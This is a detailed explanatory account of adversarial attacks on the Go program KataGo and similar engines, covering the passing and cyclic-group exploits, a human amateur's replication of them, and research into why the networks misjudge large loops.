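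Here is an invented example. A trap leads to a value of +0.9 for the adversary if the victim overlooks it and −0.8 if the victim defends, and the victim's policy head gives the defence a probability of 2%. An ordinary search soon concentrates on the defence and rates the trap close to −0.8. The adversarial search follows the defence on only one visit in 50, so its average settles near

$$0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times (-0.8) \approx 0.87$$

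and the adversary sets the trap. Against a victim that plays straight from its policy head, this is exactly the right calculation. It is too optimistic against a victim that searches, since search may find the defence.

A recursive variant fixes this by running the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. An adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would need about 2.5 million of the victim's visits to choose one move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the non-recursive version and used the recursive one only in some evaluations. They also proposed training a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the victim makes after searching, which would take much less computation.

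Wang and colleagues used a curriculum, as Timbers and colleagues had, but they varied the victim's network as well as its amount of search. KataGo's developers publish old networks from throughout its training. The adversary first played an early network and moved on to the next after winning more than half its games. Once it reached the 2022 network, the researchers could also increase the victim's search visits per move.

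### The passing attack

The first adversary trained only against victims that did not use search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network after 20.4 V100 GPU-days of training, which was 0.13% of the compute used to train that network.

The adversary's strategy looks absurd to a Go player. It secures one corner and scatters stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo could capture those stones if it kept playing, but it passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. The adversary gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for territory that still contains enemy stones. Timbers and colleagues' attacker had beaten AlphaZero with a similar trick.

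In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's final move in every game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won 1.2% of the games. The value head also predicted that KataGo would win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86.

The adversary's value head predicted a 98.6% chance of winning, and the adversary won 98.8% of its games. The mean squared error of its score forecast was 3.18, equivalent to an error of less than two points on the board. KataGo's was 49,742, or about 223 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a neural network can forecast these games correctly, and they suspect that KataGo failed because the positions were so unlike those in its self-play. The comparison somewhat favors the adversary, because its network had trained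 on about 92,000 victim-play games and so had learned how this victim behaves as well as how to evaluate positions.

The 99.5% estimate was also plausible as a judgement of the position, because KataGo controlled most of the board and would normally have won by playing on and capturing the scattered stones. When Wang and colleagues stopped it from passing early, the same network beat the same adversary every time. But the estimate was badly wrong as a forecast of the result, because KataGo's next move was a pass that lost the game. Without search, KataGo chooses its moves using the policy head alone, so the value head's mistake didn't cause the pass.

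A small amount of search nearly eliminated KataGo's losses to this attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits and to 0% at 32. When the adversary used the recursive search, which predicts the victim's moves correctly, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Two passes end the game, so a search that tries passing can quickly reach a finished game, where the rules determine the result.

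Untrained programs could exploit this weakness too. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. It won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network without search. A network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to a program that played uniformly random moves. These simple attacks usually won only because of the komi, and they stopped working once KataGo had 4 visits. The trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

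### The objection about scoring

KataGo would have won these games under the scoring that people use. Some critics therefore suggested that it had passed as a sensible human would and lost on a technicality.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was playing by rules it had trained under. Its network receives the rules in force as input, so it had the information to tell which ones applied. The team had turned off KataGo's optional features for passing in a more human-like way. The scoring rules they used were also the most common in its training games. Wu put these rules' share at a few percent of the data, or 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in details irrelevant here, such as ko and self-capture.

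That answers the objection that they tested KataGo under unfamiliar rules. The passing attack still isn't evidence that KataGo misjudges which stones are alive, because it mostly judged them correctly and then passed too soon. Even if 20% of its training games used the test rules, most used other rules, some of which may have rewarded passing at that point. The next attack answers the objection better because it wins by capturing stones, and a captured group of sixty stones is lost under any scoring rule.

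### The passing defence and the cyclic attack

To rule out the passing trick, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it couldn't pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. They also forbade moves inside that territory, because KataGo might otherwise fill in its own liberties until the stones around the territory died. The defended program was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits. The passing adversary lost every game against the defended program.

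The defence created a new weakness in positions called seki, where two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. Both players should leave a seki alone, which late in the game can mean passing. The defended program had to move instead of passing, and so lost its stones. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, and it learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It beat the defended program but lost to the original. An attack found against a defended program may work only because of the defence, so they had to test every later adversary on the original program too.

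They then repeated the whole procedure, starting from random weights, against the defended program. This curriculum was much longer. It began with a small, early KataGo network and went through eleven networks without search, ending with the 2022 network. After that, they raised the victim's visits in stages from 2 to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

The result was the original cyclic adversary. Playing with 600 visits, it won all 1,048 games against the defended victim when the victim did not search, and 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) when the victim used 4,096 visits. Against the victim without the defence, it won all 1,000 games without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. This last result matters most because the victim was an unmodified program at a clearly superhuman setting. It implies that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is roughly 0.95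 or more, out of a maximum of 1. The adversary kept winning most of its games when the victim used far more visits, and Tseng and colleagues later trained similar adversaries against retrained networks.

| Adversary | Training (V100 GPU-days) | Share of victim's training | Victim | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 20.4 | 0.13% | undefended, no search | 99.9% |
| Cyclic, early version | 749.6 | 4.7% | defended, 4,096 visits | 64.6% |
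| Cyclic, later version | 1,206.2 | 7.6% | defended, 4,096 visits | 94% |
| Cyclic, final version | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | defended, 4,096 visits | 95.7% |

Training the final version took about 14% as much computation as training the victim, but only about a million games, less than 2% of the victim's total. Most of the computation went into running the victim's search during the later stages of the curriculum. The 14% is probably an overestimate, because Wang and colleagues could only put a lower bound on the computation used to train KataGo. That bound assumes that later training data took at least as much computation to produce as earlier data, which they acknowledge might not hold because reusing old evaluations could have saved computation.

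The exploit took 14% as much computation as a very large training run, which is a lot for one exploit. But nearly half of that computation went toward raising the win rate from 94% to 95.7% and preparing the adversary for victims with even more search.

The adversary won by a different method before it turned to cyclic groups. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, examined games from throughout its 545 million training steps. He found no consistent strategy in the early games. By about 220 million steps, the adversary was beating the 2022 network, which played without search, by luring it into forming a large group with few liberties. The adversary left kos and single stones around that group, and the victim could have captured them. The victim often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, which let the adversary capture both.

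This earlier method almost never worked at 4,096 visits, because the capture usually came immediately after the mistake, where a search could find it. The method also worked less and less well against the weakest network in the curriculum. That network tended to make unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group.

From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked cyclic groups, but it struggled against victims that used search until nearly 500 million steps. The expert thinks this was because its captures had been too quick. Successful attacks on the victim with 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the point when the group could no longer be saved and its capture, and only late versions of the adversary produced such positions reliably.

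Two other results support the view that the adversary wins through this one kind of position. It trained on boards from 7 by 7 upwards but won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the same sizes on which it builds the loop. Giving it more than 600 visits per move didn't help and may have hurt its play, whereas a player that won by calculating better than its opponent should have gained from more calculation.

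Wang and colleagues published game records on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In six games without search, the adversary won by between 106.5 and 137.5 points. Of the ten published games at 4,096 visits, it won eight, most by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it has almost nothing left when the capture fails.

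### One game from bait to capture

The expert's commentary on one game shows how the trap works. KataGo played Black, with the passing defence and 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, playing White, made poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning rose above 90% before move 10. A strong human player would have rated Black's position just as highly.

At move 20 the adversary began to place the bait, a small square group of four white stones in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by any normal judgement. Elsewhere the adversary played close to the edge, on the second and third lines, and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that this helps later. KataGo is so strong in the centre that it often doesn't answer the adversary's moves there.

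Black's stones surrounded the bait and connected on the far side, forming a closed loop. At move 74, White began using the supposedly dead stones to help build a second ring around the loop. The ring took more than a hundred moves to build, and Black could have escaped at almost any time.

KataGo, playing Black, had its last chance to save the loop at move 189. A simple connecting or escaping move would have saved it and won the game by a huge margin, and the expert thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that the loop could not be defended. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover from losing the loop.

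KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often only one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly first. In one randomly chosen game, it jumped back and forth during a ko fight from move 248 to move 272 before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimate changes much more slowly and is less confident.

Wang and colleagues measured the error in KataGo's win predictions with the value head's training loss, $-\log q$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of the actual result. If a player loses, the error is 4.6 if it had given itself a 99% chance of winning and 0.01 if it had given itself a 1% chance. In the games that KataGo lost at 4,096 visits, the error stayed well above its level in self-play until about 40 or 50 moves before the end. The defence against passing makes the players fill in nearly the whole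 board, so games can continue long after the capture.

This measure combines two different mistakes. Black was winning the annotated game up to move 188, so an estimate of 99% would have been right about the position and wrong only about how KataGo was going to play it. After move 189, the same estimate would have been wrong about the position itself, because even perfect play couldn't have saved the group. The short stretch of false confidence after the decisive mistake is better evidence than the long stretch before it that the network can't tell a dead cyclic group from a living one.

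The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. Each contained a cyclic group or one that was a single stone short of closing. In four, the adversary could have captured the group immediately or on its next turn, but let it escape. This sometimes happened because the adversary used the simpler search, which models the victim as playing without search. It gave the victim's saving move too low a probability, so the adversary delayed the capture. The recursive search found the right move in such cases.

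In the other six games, KataGo broke out of the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. It may have detected the danger, but the expert notes that the moves were also typical of a player tidying up a game it expects to win, so KataGo may have escaped by luck.

### Novices beat the adversary

One of Wang's co-authors, a novice at Go, played against the adversaries himself. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White, and he beat the passing adversary overwhelmingly with both colours. Wang and colleagues then put the cyclic adversary on the public Go server KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games, and the server ranked it at around 17 kyu. Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a complete beginner down to 1, with dan ranks above them for stronger amateurs, so 17 kyu is a novice's rank.

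The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but an amateur beat the adversary. The researchers had therefore not found a way to train a stronger Go program with less compute, and the adversary's advantage must come from something specific to KataGo.

The rank of 17 kyu is a less certain measure of the adversary's general skill. The adversary's search used KataGo's policy head to predict its human opponents' moves, and people at that level play very differently. It might have won more games with an accurate model of its opponents. Wang and colleagues doubt that this would have made much difference, because their adversaries often did badly even against KataGo networks they had not trained on. The adversary would have to be far stronger to change the conclusion, since nobody at any human rank could expect to win 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by playing well.

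KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their adversaries did.

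## Human players and other Go programs

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained runs KataGo's network at every move to predict KataGo's replies, but a human can use its strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who analysed the adversary's games, understood the idea behind them well enough to beat KataGo himself. The adversary had therefore found more than long sequences of moves that happen to fool one network, which no human could memorise.

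### How Pelrine beat KataGo

Pelrine is a strong amateur. The Financial Times reported his wins in February 2023 and put him one level below the top amateur rank, in a passage that the American Go Association reprinted. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post from the same month on the forum LessWrong, compares him to an international master in chess. He learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records. He had no help from a program while he played, according to *Human games*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the paper's authors worked.

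Wang and colleagues outline his plan, and the LessWrong post adds practical detail:

1. Build a small group inside an area that the program controls. It needs barely enough room to live, and stones that look dead can also work.
2. Let the program surround this group, so that its surrounding stones join up into a loop.
3. Surround the loop from outside. These outer stones don't need two eyes, but they must keep the loop from breaking out to the rest of the board.
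4. Fill the loop's liberties, even if counting suggests that the program will win the race. It will often play elsewhere instead of fighting.
5. Throughout, hold enough of the rest of the board that capturing the loop wins the game.

The fourth step would fail against a competent human. Suppose the loop has ten liberties, the attacker's stones have six, and the attacker moves first. The attacker needs ten moves to capture the loop, which gives the defender nine turns before the capture. The defender needs only six of those turns to capture the attacker's stones, so the attacker wins only if the defender plays elsewhere at least four times.

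In one game, Pelrine played White against KataGo, which used 100,000 visits per move. He had the inner group ready by move 36. By move 95, Black's best move was to fill the gap in the loop, so completing the loop was not in itself a mistake. Pelrine had surrounded the loop by move 122, when KataGo could still have defended. By move 210, none of Black's stones in that part of the board could escape, and KataGo resigned. KataGo used a new network that Wu had trained for a tournament, and FAR AI expected it to be at least as strong as the 2022 network.

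Pelrine's best-documented results are against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS. It was the strongest program available to play there at the time. He won 14 of 15 games, and in the one he lost he still captured the loop, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones, extra stones that the weaker player normally gets at the start. Wang and colleagues say a human professional with a nine-stone handicap would beat virtually any opponent, human or machine. The extra stones made the inner group harder to build, because the program surrounded it from the start. At move 141, Pelrine's encirclement was complete but full of holes, and JBXKata005 could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones. It did neither, and resigned after losing the group at move 227.

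With only 15 games, the 95% confidence interval for Pelrine's win rate is wide, from about 68% to almost 100%. But luck can't plausibly explain his 14 wins, since a player with a 1% chance of winning each game would win 14 of 15 about once in $10^{27}$ attempts. A more important limitation is that the results come from one unusually skilled player who had studied the attack closely and could adjust between games, while the program stayed the same. They show what a strong, well-prepared amateur could do, but not how often an average club player would succeed.

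All the computer help came before the games, but Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go playing AI* described Pelrine as using another program's suggestions, and PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* joked about humans obeying a machine's orders. PC Gamer also called the opponent in the 15 games KataGo, without saying that it was a customised version on a public server. Mezha.Media quoted Pelrine as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

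### Attacks on other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested their adversary, without further training, against two programs it had never played. ELF OpenGo, the program from which KataGo's rating estimate starts, used 80,000 visits per move. Leela Zero, an open-source program that also learned by self-play, used up to 40,000. At these settings, each program won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network with 128 visits, a version Wang and colleagues consider superhuman.

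The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3% to 12% and 1% to 8%, so the difference between the two programs may be due to chance. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, confirmed in the LessWrong discussion that the adversary won these games with the cyclic attack.

One possible reason for the low win rates is that the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and those predictions were often wrong. Tony Wang said that modelling the other programs properly would have taken a lot of extra software work, and he wasn't sure it would have helped. Wu suggested in the same discussion that the adversary's training specifically against KataGo mattered more. He thought other programs' styles might also make the loop easier or harder to set up.

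Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary had. He won 6 of 9 games when Leela Zero used 4,096 visits, and he also beat it at 100,000 visits. A human can change plans when the opponent does something unexpected, and a player of Pelrine's strength can defend the rest of the board, which the adversary does badly. The comparison is inexact, though, because Leela Zero could search about ten times as much against the adversary as it did in those nine games.

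Wang and colleagues state that people outside the team reproduced the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the strong Chinese program FineArt, but they give no game counts. For Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, Tony Wang cited only a video on the Chinese site Bilibili of it misjudging prepared positions. He pointed out that this doesn't prove a player could create such a position from an empty board. Wu entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program built on AlphaZero's method, and found that all three badly misjudged cyclic groups.

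| Program | Evidence of the weakness | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Adversary won 8 of 132; Pelrine won 6 of 9 and also won at 100,000 visits; Wu's test positions | Counts and published games |
| ELF OpenGo | Adversary won 5 of 142; wins by other people; Wu's test positions | Count for the adversary only |
| FineArt | Wins by other people; test positions in a video | No game counts |
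| Sai | Wins by other people | No game counts |
| Golaxy | Test positions in a video | No full games cited |
| MiniGo | Wu's test positions | Described in a forum comment |

The human replications don't establish a success rate, because players who tried the attack and failed had little reason to publish their games. The replications also differed in how much search the programs used and how carefully the settings were recorded. Still, even a few genuine wins by this method are hard to explain unless the programs share the weakness. The attack also can't depend on an exact order of moves, since Pelrine varied the attack from game to game and used it against programs whose replies differ from KataGo's. The programs have similar training methods and networks, so the shared weakness alone doesn't show which of these causes it.

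### The dispute over "superhuman"

An earlier version of the LessWrong post claimed that Go had been "unsolved". Readers objected that solving a game means working out the result under perfect play, which nobody had done for Go on the full board. The author changed the wording to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, and the debate turned to that claim.

One critic replied that the attack showed a fault in one program, because the adversary had done poorly against Leela Zero. Tony Wang answered that even a 3.5% win rate is remarkable against such an opponent. A player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human, then rated 3828, would be rated about 3245, which is among the world's top 250. The programs are stronger than that human, so by ordinary standards the adversary should be at least a top professional, but it loses to Wang, a weak amateur. The critic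 withdrew the objection.

Wang's argument shows that both programs have a flaw, but not that the flaw is severe. Perfect play scores 0 on the exploitability scale. The 5 wins in 142 games against ELF OpenGo give an average score of −0.93, which alone puts no useful lower bound on its exploitability. Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero, for an average of +0.33. This is better evidence of a serious weakness, though the sample is tiny.

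The same critic questioned whether a human had really beaten KataGo, since finding the strategy had taken up to 14% as much computation as training the program. The post's author compared this to using a computer to prepare for a chess match against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. If the computer finds a flaw in one of Carlsen's openings and a player remembers it and wins, the player has beaten Carlsen. The critic thought the case was less clear if the computer could first play millions of games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen.

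Whoever deserves the credit, the strategy was simple enough for a person to learn and use unaided, which matters more for judging how reliable the programs are. The post's author added that a weak player could hardly expect to exploit any flaw in Carlsen's play the way the adversary exploits KataGo's. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, wrote in *David beats Go-liath* that "superhuman" ability "isn't always what you think", even within a narrow field.

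A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how the best human fares without the cyclic attack. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, against KataGo. Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours for each game, plus 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns.

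Shin resigned the first game. In the second, both players followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin later cut a large white group in two and won by 4.5 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points. He won both games through ordinary good play with a two-stone head start. Shin told The Korea Times that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

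PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, from September 2026, calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had beaten it without a handicap more than three years earlier.

KataGo is superhuman in even games against people who play ordinary Go, including the best player in the world, but the claim that no human could beat it was false by early 2023. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win two games out of three, while Pelrine, an amateur, could give a version of KataGo nine stones and still win.

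## Why the network misjudges cyclic groups

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack in 2022 and 2023 probably all used convolutional networks. They also learned by playing against themselves, and large loops were almost certainly rare in those games. Any of these could explain the weakness. Researchers have edited positions to see what changes the network's evaluation, recorded its internal workings, and trained other kinds of network. The edited positions give good evidence that the loop itself causes the error, but nobody has shown what the network computes when it misjudges a loop.

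### Counting liberties around a loop

David Wu proposed an explanation in February 2023, in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, because each layer passes information from a point only to its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over dozens of layers. In Wu's example, a stone with one liberty directly above it receives a count of three from its neighbour to the east and passes a count of four to its neighbour to the west. Counts also travel in the other direction, and each stone can add the counts from both sides.

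Passing partial liberty counts from stone to stone works for any group that branches like a tree, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. A loop has no end where the counting stops, so the partial counts keep circulating and add the same liberties again each time around. As a result, the network judges the group to be much safer than it is.

A simple model shows the size of the error. Number the stones of a ring clockwise, and let $\ell(i)$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, with no liberty touching two stones. After $t$ layers, the total at stone $i$ is

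$$T_t(i) = \ell(i) + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\ell(i-k) + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\ell(i+k)$$

The two sums are the counts arriving from either side. In a closed ring of $n$ stones, the numbering wraps around, so after $n$ layers each sum covers the whole ring.

Suppose 20 black stones form a rectangular ring, five points by seven, around a living white group. The ring has five liberties and the white stones surrounding it have eight, so White wins the race to capture and the ring is dead, whoever moves first. Now suppose a white stone replaces one corner stone of the ring, which has no liberties of its own. The other 19 black stones are still connected and still have five liberties, but they now form a chain with two ends, where a running count of liberties along the stones would stop.

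| Layers | Total at each stone, closed ring | Total at each stone, broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or 6 | at most 5 |
| 20 | 10 or 11 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 or 21 | 5 |

After 20 layers, the closed ring appears to have more liberties than White's eight, so a network using this rule would predict that Black wins a race Black has already lost. The 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, enough to go around the ring twice. Its actual method must be more complicated, since real groups have side branches and liberties that touch several stones.

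Wu thinks small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can take in the whole shape and such rings are extremely common. He estimates that large loops that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Training therefore barely penalizes a counting rule that fails only on large loops, and a correct rule would be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity.

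Another comment in the discussion compares this to a common programming mistake, which is to count liberties by moving from stone to stone without recording the points already visited. Such code is shorter and works on tree-shaped groups, but it fails on loops. A network may likewise learn the simpler procedure because it needs less memory and almost always gives the right answer.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. He acknowledged that the details might be wrong, but thought the main reason for the failure was convolution combined with the scarcity of large loops.

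Overcounting liberties may not fully explain why the network misjudges loops. KataGo's inputs mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so once a loop is down to three, the network receives the exact number. Yet KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often collapses only one move before the capture. Perhaps the network gives its own inflated count more weight than the input, or perhaps it misjudges something besides liberties.

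The network may misjudge cyclic groups partly because of their eyes. An eye is normally false, meaning it doesn't help a group to live, if some of the stones around it connect to the rest only through the eye itself. In a cyclic group, those stones may also connect around the loop, so an eye that looks false can be real. Wang and colleagues quote a message from Wu about the cyclic positions he chose in December 2022 for KataGo to train on. He included contrasting examples with different numbers of liberties and others with different numbers of these eyes.

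### Positions that differ by a stone or two

Wu based his explanation partly on edited positions. He compared closed rings with similar positions in which the surrounding stones still enclose a group but don't form a loop. KataGo consistently misjudged the closed rings and had no trouble with the open ones. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. The post's author had doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that the failures occur when the stones form a loop, wherever the liberties are. He gave no figures for these comparisons.

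Wang and colleagues made more tightly controlled pairs, each with a closed loop in one position and a broken or incomplete one in the other:

- They built one pair by hand, with few moves available. Swapping the colours of two adjacent stones opens or closes the loop. The score, the best next moves, and the liberties and status of every group stay the same.
- Another pair comes from a game that one of the paper's authors played against KataGo. Changing the colour of a single stone breaks the loop and alters the score by at most one point, which doesn't affect who is winning.
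- A third pair is based on one of the adversary's games. Moving one stone to the next point leaves the loop open, though it could still be completed. Here the group is alive and KataGo is winning, whereas in the other two pairs the group is dead.

Many versions of KataGo gave very different evaluations of the two positions in each of the dead-group pairs, though Wang and colleagues don't report the estimates. A competent player would judge both positions the same way, because they don't differ in anything that matters for the fight.

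This comparison is strong evidence because the researchers changed the loop and kept nearly everything else the same. If KataGo overrated large groups in the centre, it should have overrated the broken group too. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the difference either, because the broken position is almost as strange as the closed one. The main weakness is that the researchers used only a few pairs and chose them by hand.

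The pairs don't show why a loop has this effect. Either double counting or a learned tendency to treat any closed loop as safe would produce it. Varying the ring's liberties while keeping the ring itself fixed could distinguish the two. In the example above, one lap doubles the count, so a double-counting network should rate the ring as safe with five liberties against White's eight but dead with three. A network that treats every loop as safe should wrongly rate it as safe in both cases. No such test seems to have been published.

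KataGo sometimes misjudges loops that are one stone short of closing. This is hard to explain with the simplest version of Wu's theory, because a gap should stop the count. Pelrine thinks the network probably still treats these groups as loops. Its evaluation may already account for the move that would close the gap.

### A trace at layer 26

Wang and colleagues then looked inside the network for the source of the error. Each layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. The researchers compared activations across nine successive versions of KataGo playing without search: the 2022 network, four earlier versions and four later ones. The last two had trained partly on cyclic positions.

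Wang and colleagues first compared the network versions' activations on the closed-loop position from the author's game. Ordinary training changed the activations fairly little between versions, but the two retrained versions differed much more. The activations differed little up to about layer 11. After that, the newest version gradually diverged from the others, and the gap became pronounced around layer 16 and especially around layers 21 and 22. They concluded that the misjudgement probably arises in the later layers.

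Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 stood out. In the clearest cases, labelled M4 and K15 in the researchers' plots, the activations of the 2022 network differed from those of the newest retrained version across the entire board. Earlier layers had some whole-board differences, but they were small.

The same channels stood out when the researchers compared a closed loop with a broken one in the 2022 network alone. They stood out in the hand-built pair and the pair from the author's game, and more faintly in the pair where the group was alive. Retraining therefore changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the loop did.

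As a control, Wang and colleagues took a position from the adversary's game in which the loop was already broken. They changed the latest move without affecting the loop or the state of the game. M4 and K15 showed nothing unusual, so these channels don't react to every small change on the board.

The researchers recorded the activations without changing them, so the study shows that they correlate with the error but not that they cause it. Wang and colleagues say the error may not originate in these channels, since the retrained networks already differed from the 2022 network several layers earlier.

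Breaking the loop also changes KataGo's evaluation of who is winning. A channel that only encoded this evaluation would therefore differ between the two positions, even if it had no part in the mistake. Such a channel would be expected to show the whole-board pattern, because KataGo's averaging layers spread global information to every point. The control doesn't rule this out, since its two positions were equivalent and KataGo probably evaluated them alike. The pair with the living group is better evidence that the channels respond to loops, because the channels still changed somewhat even though the same player was winning in both positions.

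To test whether M4 and K15 contribute to the error, researchers could run the network on the closed loop but replace the activations in those channels with the ones from the broken loop. If the evaluation then became correct, the channels would be carrying the error towards the output. If it didn't change, they would probably be by-products. Even a positive result wouldn't explain how the earlier layers produce the error.

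Wang and colleagues suggested making targeted changes to these channels, but no published study seems to have tested this by October 2026. In the LessWrong discussion, Haoxing Du, who had studied the inner workings of Leela Zero's policy network, said she hadn't looked at the attack itself but thought it would probably not be very hard to get a rough idea of why it works. But a group that had studied a related problem about counting liberties hadn't got far.

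### A transformer trained by self-play

If the short reach of convolutions causes the error, a network without that limit should avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, which divides the board into squares of two by two points and can pass information directly between any two squares in each layer. Wu had said beforehand that the result could go either way.

The transformer used the same inputs and the same kinds of output as KataGo. Its strongest version had 16 layers and about 29 million parameters. Tseng and colleagues trained it only on self-play games by their transformers, so it couldn't have learned the weakness from KataGo's games. They started with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 and 16 layers, training each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it began its own self-play.

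The team estimates that training would have taken 563 V100 GPU-days with efficient settings. The actual run took 1,247 GPU-days because they had used a slower number format.

At 32,768 visits per move, the transformer had an estimated rating of 3,863, just below the highest rating any human had reached. It also climbed to ninth place on the Go server KGS, though strong professionals rarely play there. But transformers were a less efficient way to build a strong player than convolutional networks. A ten-block convolutional network, trained as a control with similar settings for 121 GPU-days, was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many parameters.

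The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, close to the 3.5% it won against ELF OpenGo. Ordinary skill does not easily explain either result. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer for an estimated 409 GPU-days. The fine-tuned adversary won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

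The new adversary still won by capturing loops, though it used smaller inner groups and filled more of the board. *Vision transformer*, a page on FAR AI's website, describes one of the adversary's games. The adversary had built its inner group by move 49, and the transformer completed a loop around it at move 248. The transformer captured the inner group at move 255, but the adversary built another in the same space. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the loop, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

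Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack of his own. He had reproduced several of the new attacks by hand, and this was the easiest.

The convolutional control was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploited was not unique to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and their vulnerability to the original adversary increased as they grew stronger. Each time the researchers switched to a larger, untrained transformer, vulnerability fell at first but rose again quickly as the new network learned from the earlier games. At equal strength, the transformer seemed slightly less vulnerable than the convolutional network.

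Tseng and colleagues' experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without being convolutional. They concluded that convolutional networks are not the cause, but convolutional and non-convolutional networks could fail for different reasons, and convolution might make the failure worse.

A comparison of two versions of a position suggests that the two kinds of network make a similar mistake. Tseng and colleagues built an 11 by 11 board position in which Black is winning. With the loop closed, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% over ten trials at 512 visits. Swapping one stone to break the loop reduced this to 1.7%.

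A transformer could also learn Wu's faulty counting rule. It can pass counts between neighbouring points as a convolutional network does, and its design doesn't require it to track which stones it has already counted. A weaker form of Wu's theory could therefore still hold, in which a network, convolutional or not, learns a simple rule that works on nearly all its training games.

The transformer shared another weakness with early versions of KataGo. Ryan Li, one of the professionals hired to play it, won their first game after choosing the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult corner opening. KataGo's developers had fixed the same weakness by adding positions from that opening to its training, but the transformer had trained without them. In the rematch, Li agreed to avoid the opening and lost. This one game is weak evidence that self-play can leave the same gaps in networks with different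 designs.

### A hybrid network trained on human games

A different experiment gave a more favourable result for transformers. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer blocks in a network called ResTNet. They compared a ten-block convolutional network with a ResTNet of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human amateurs instead of using self-play.

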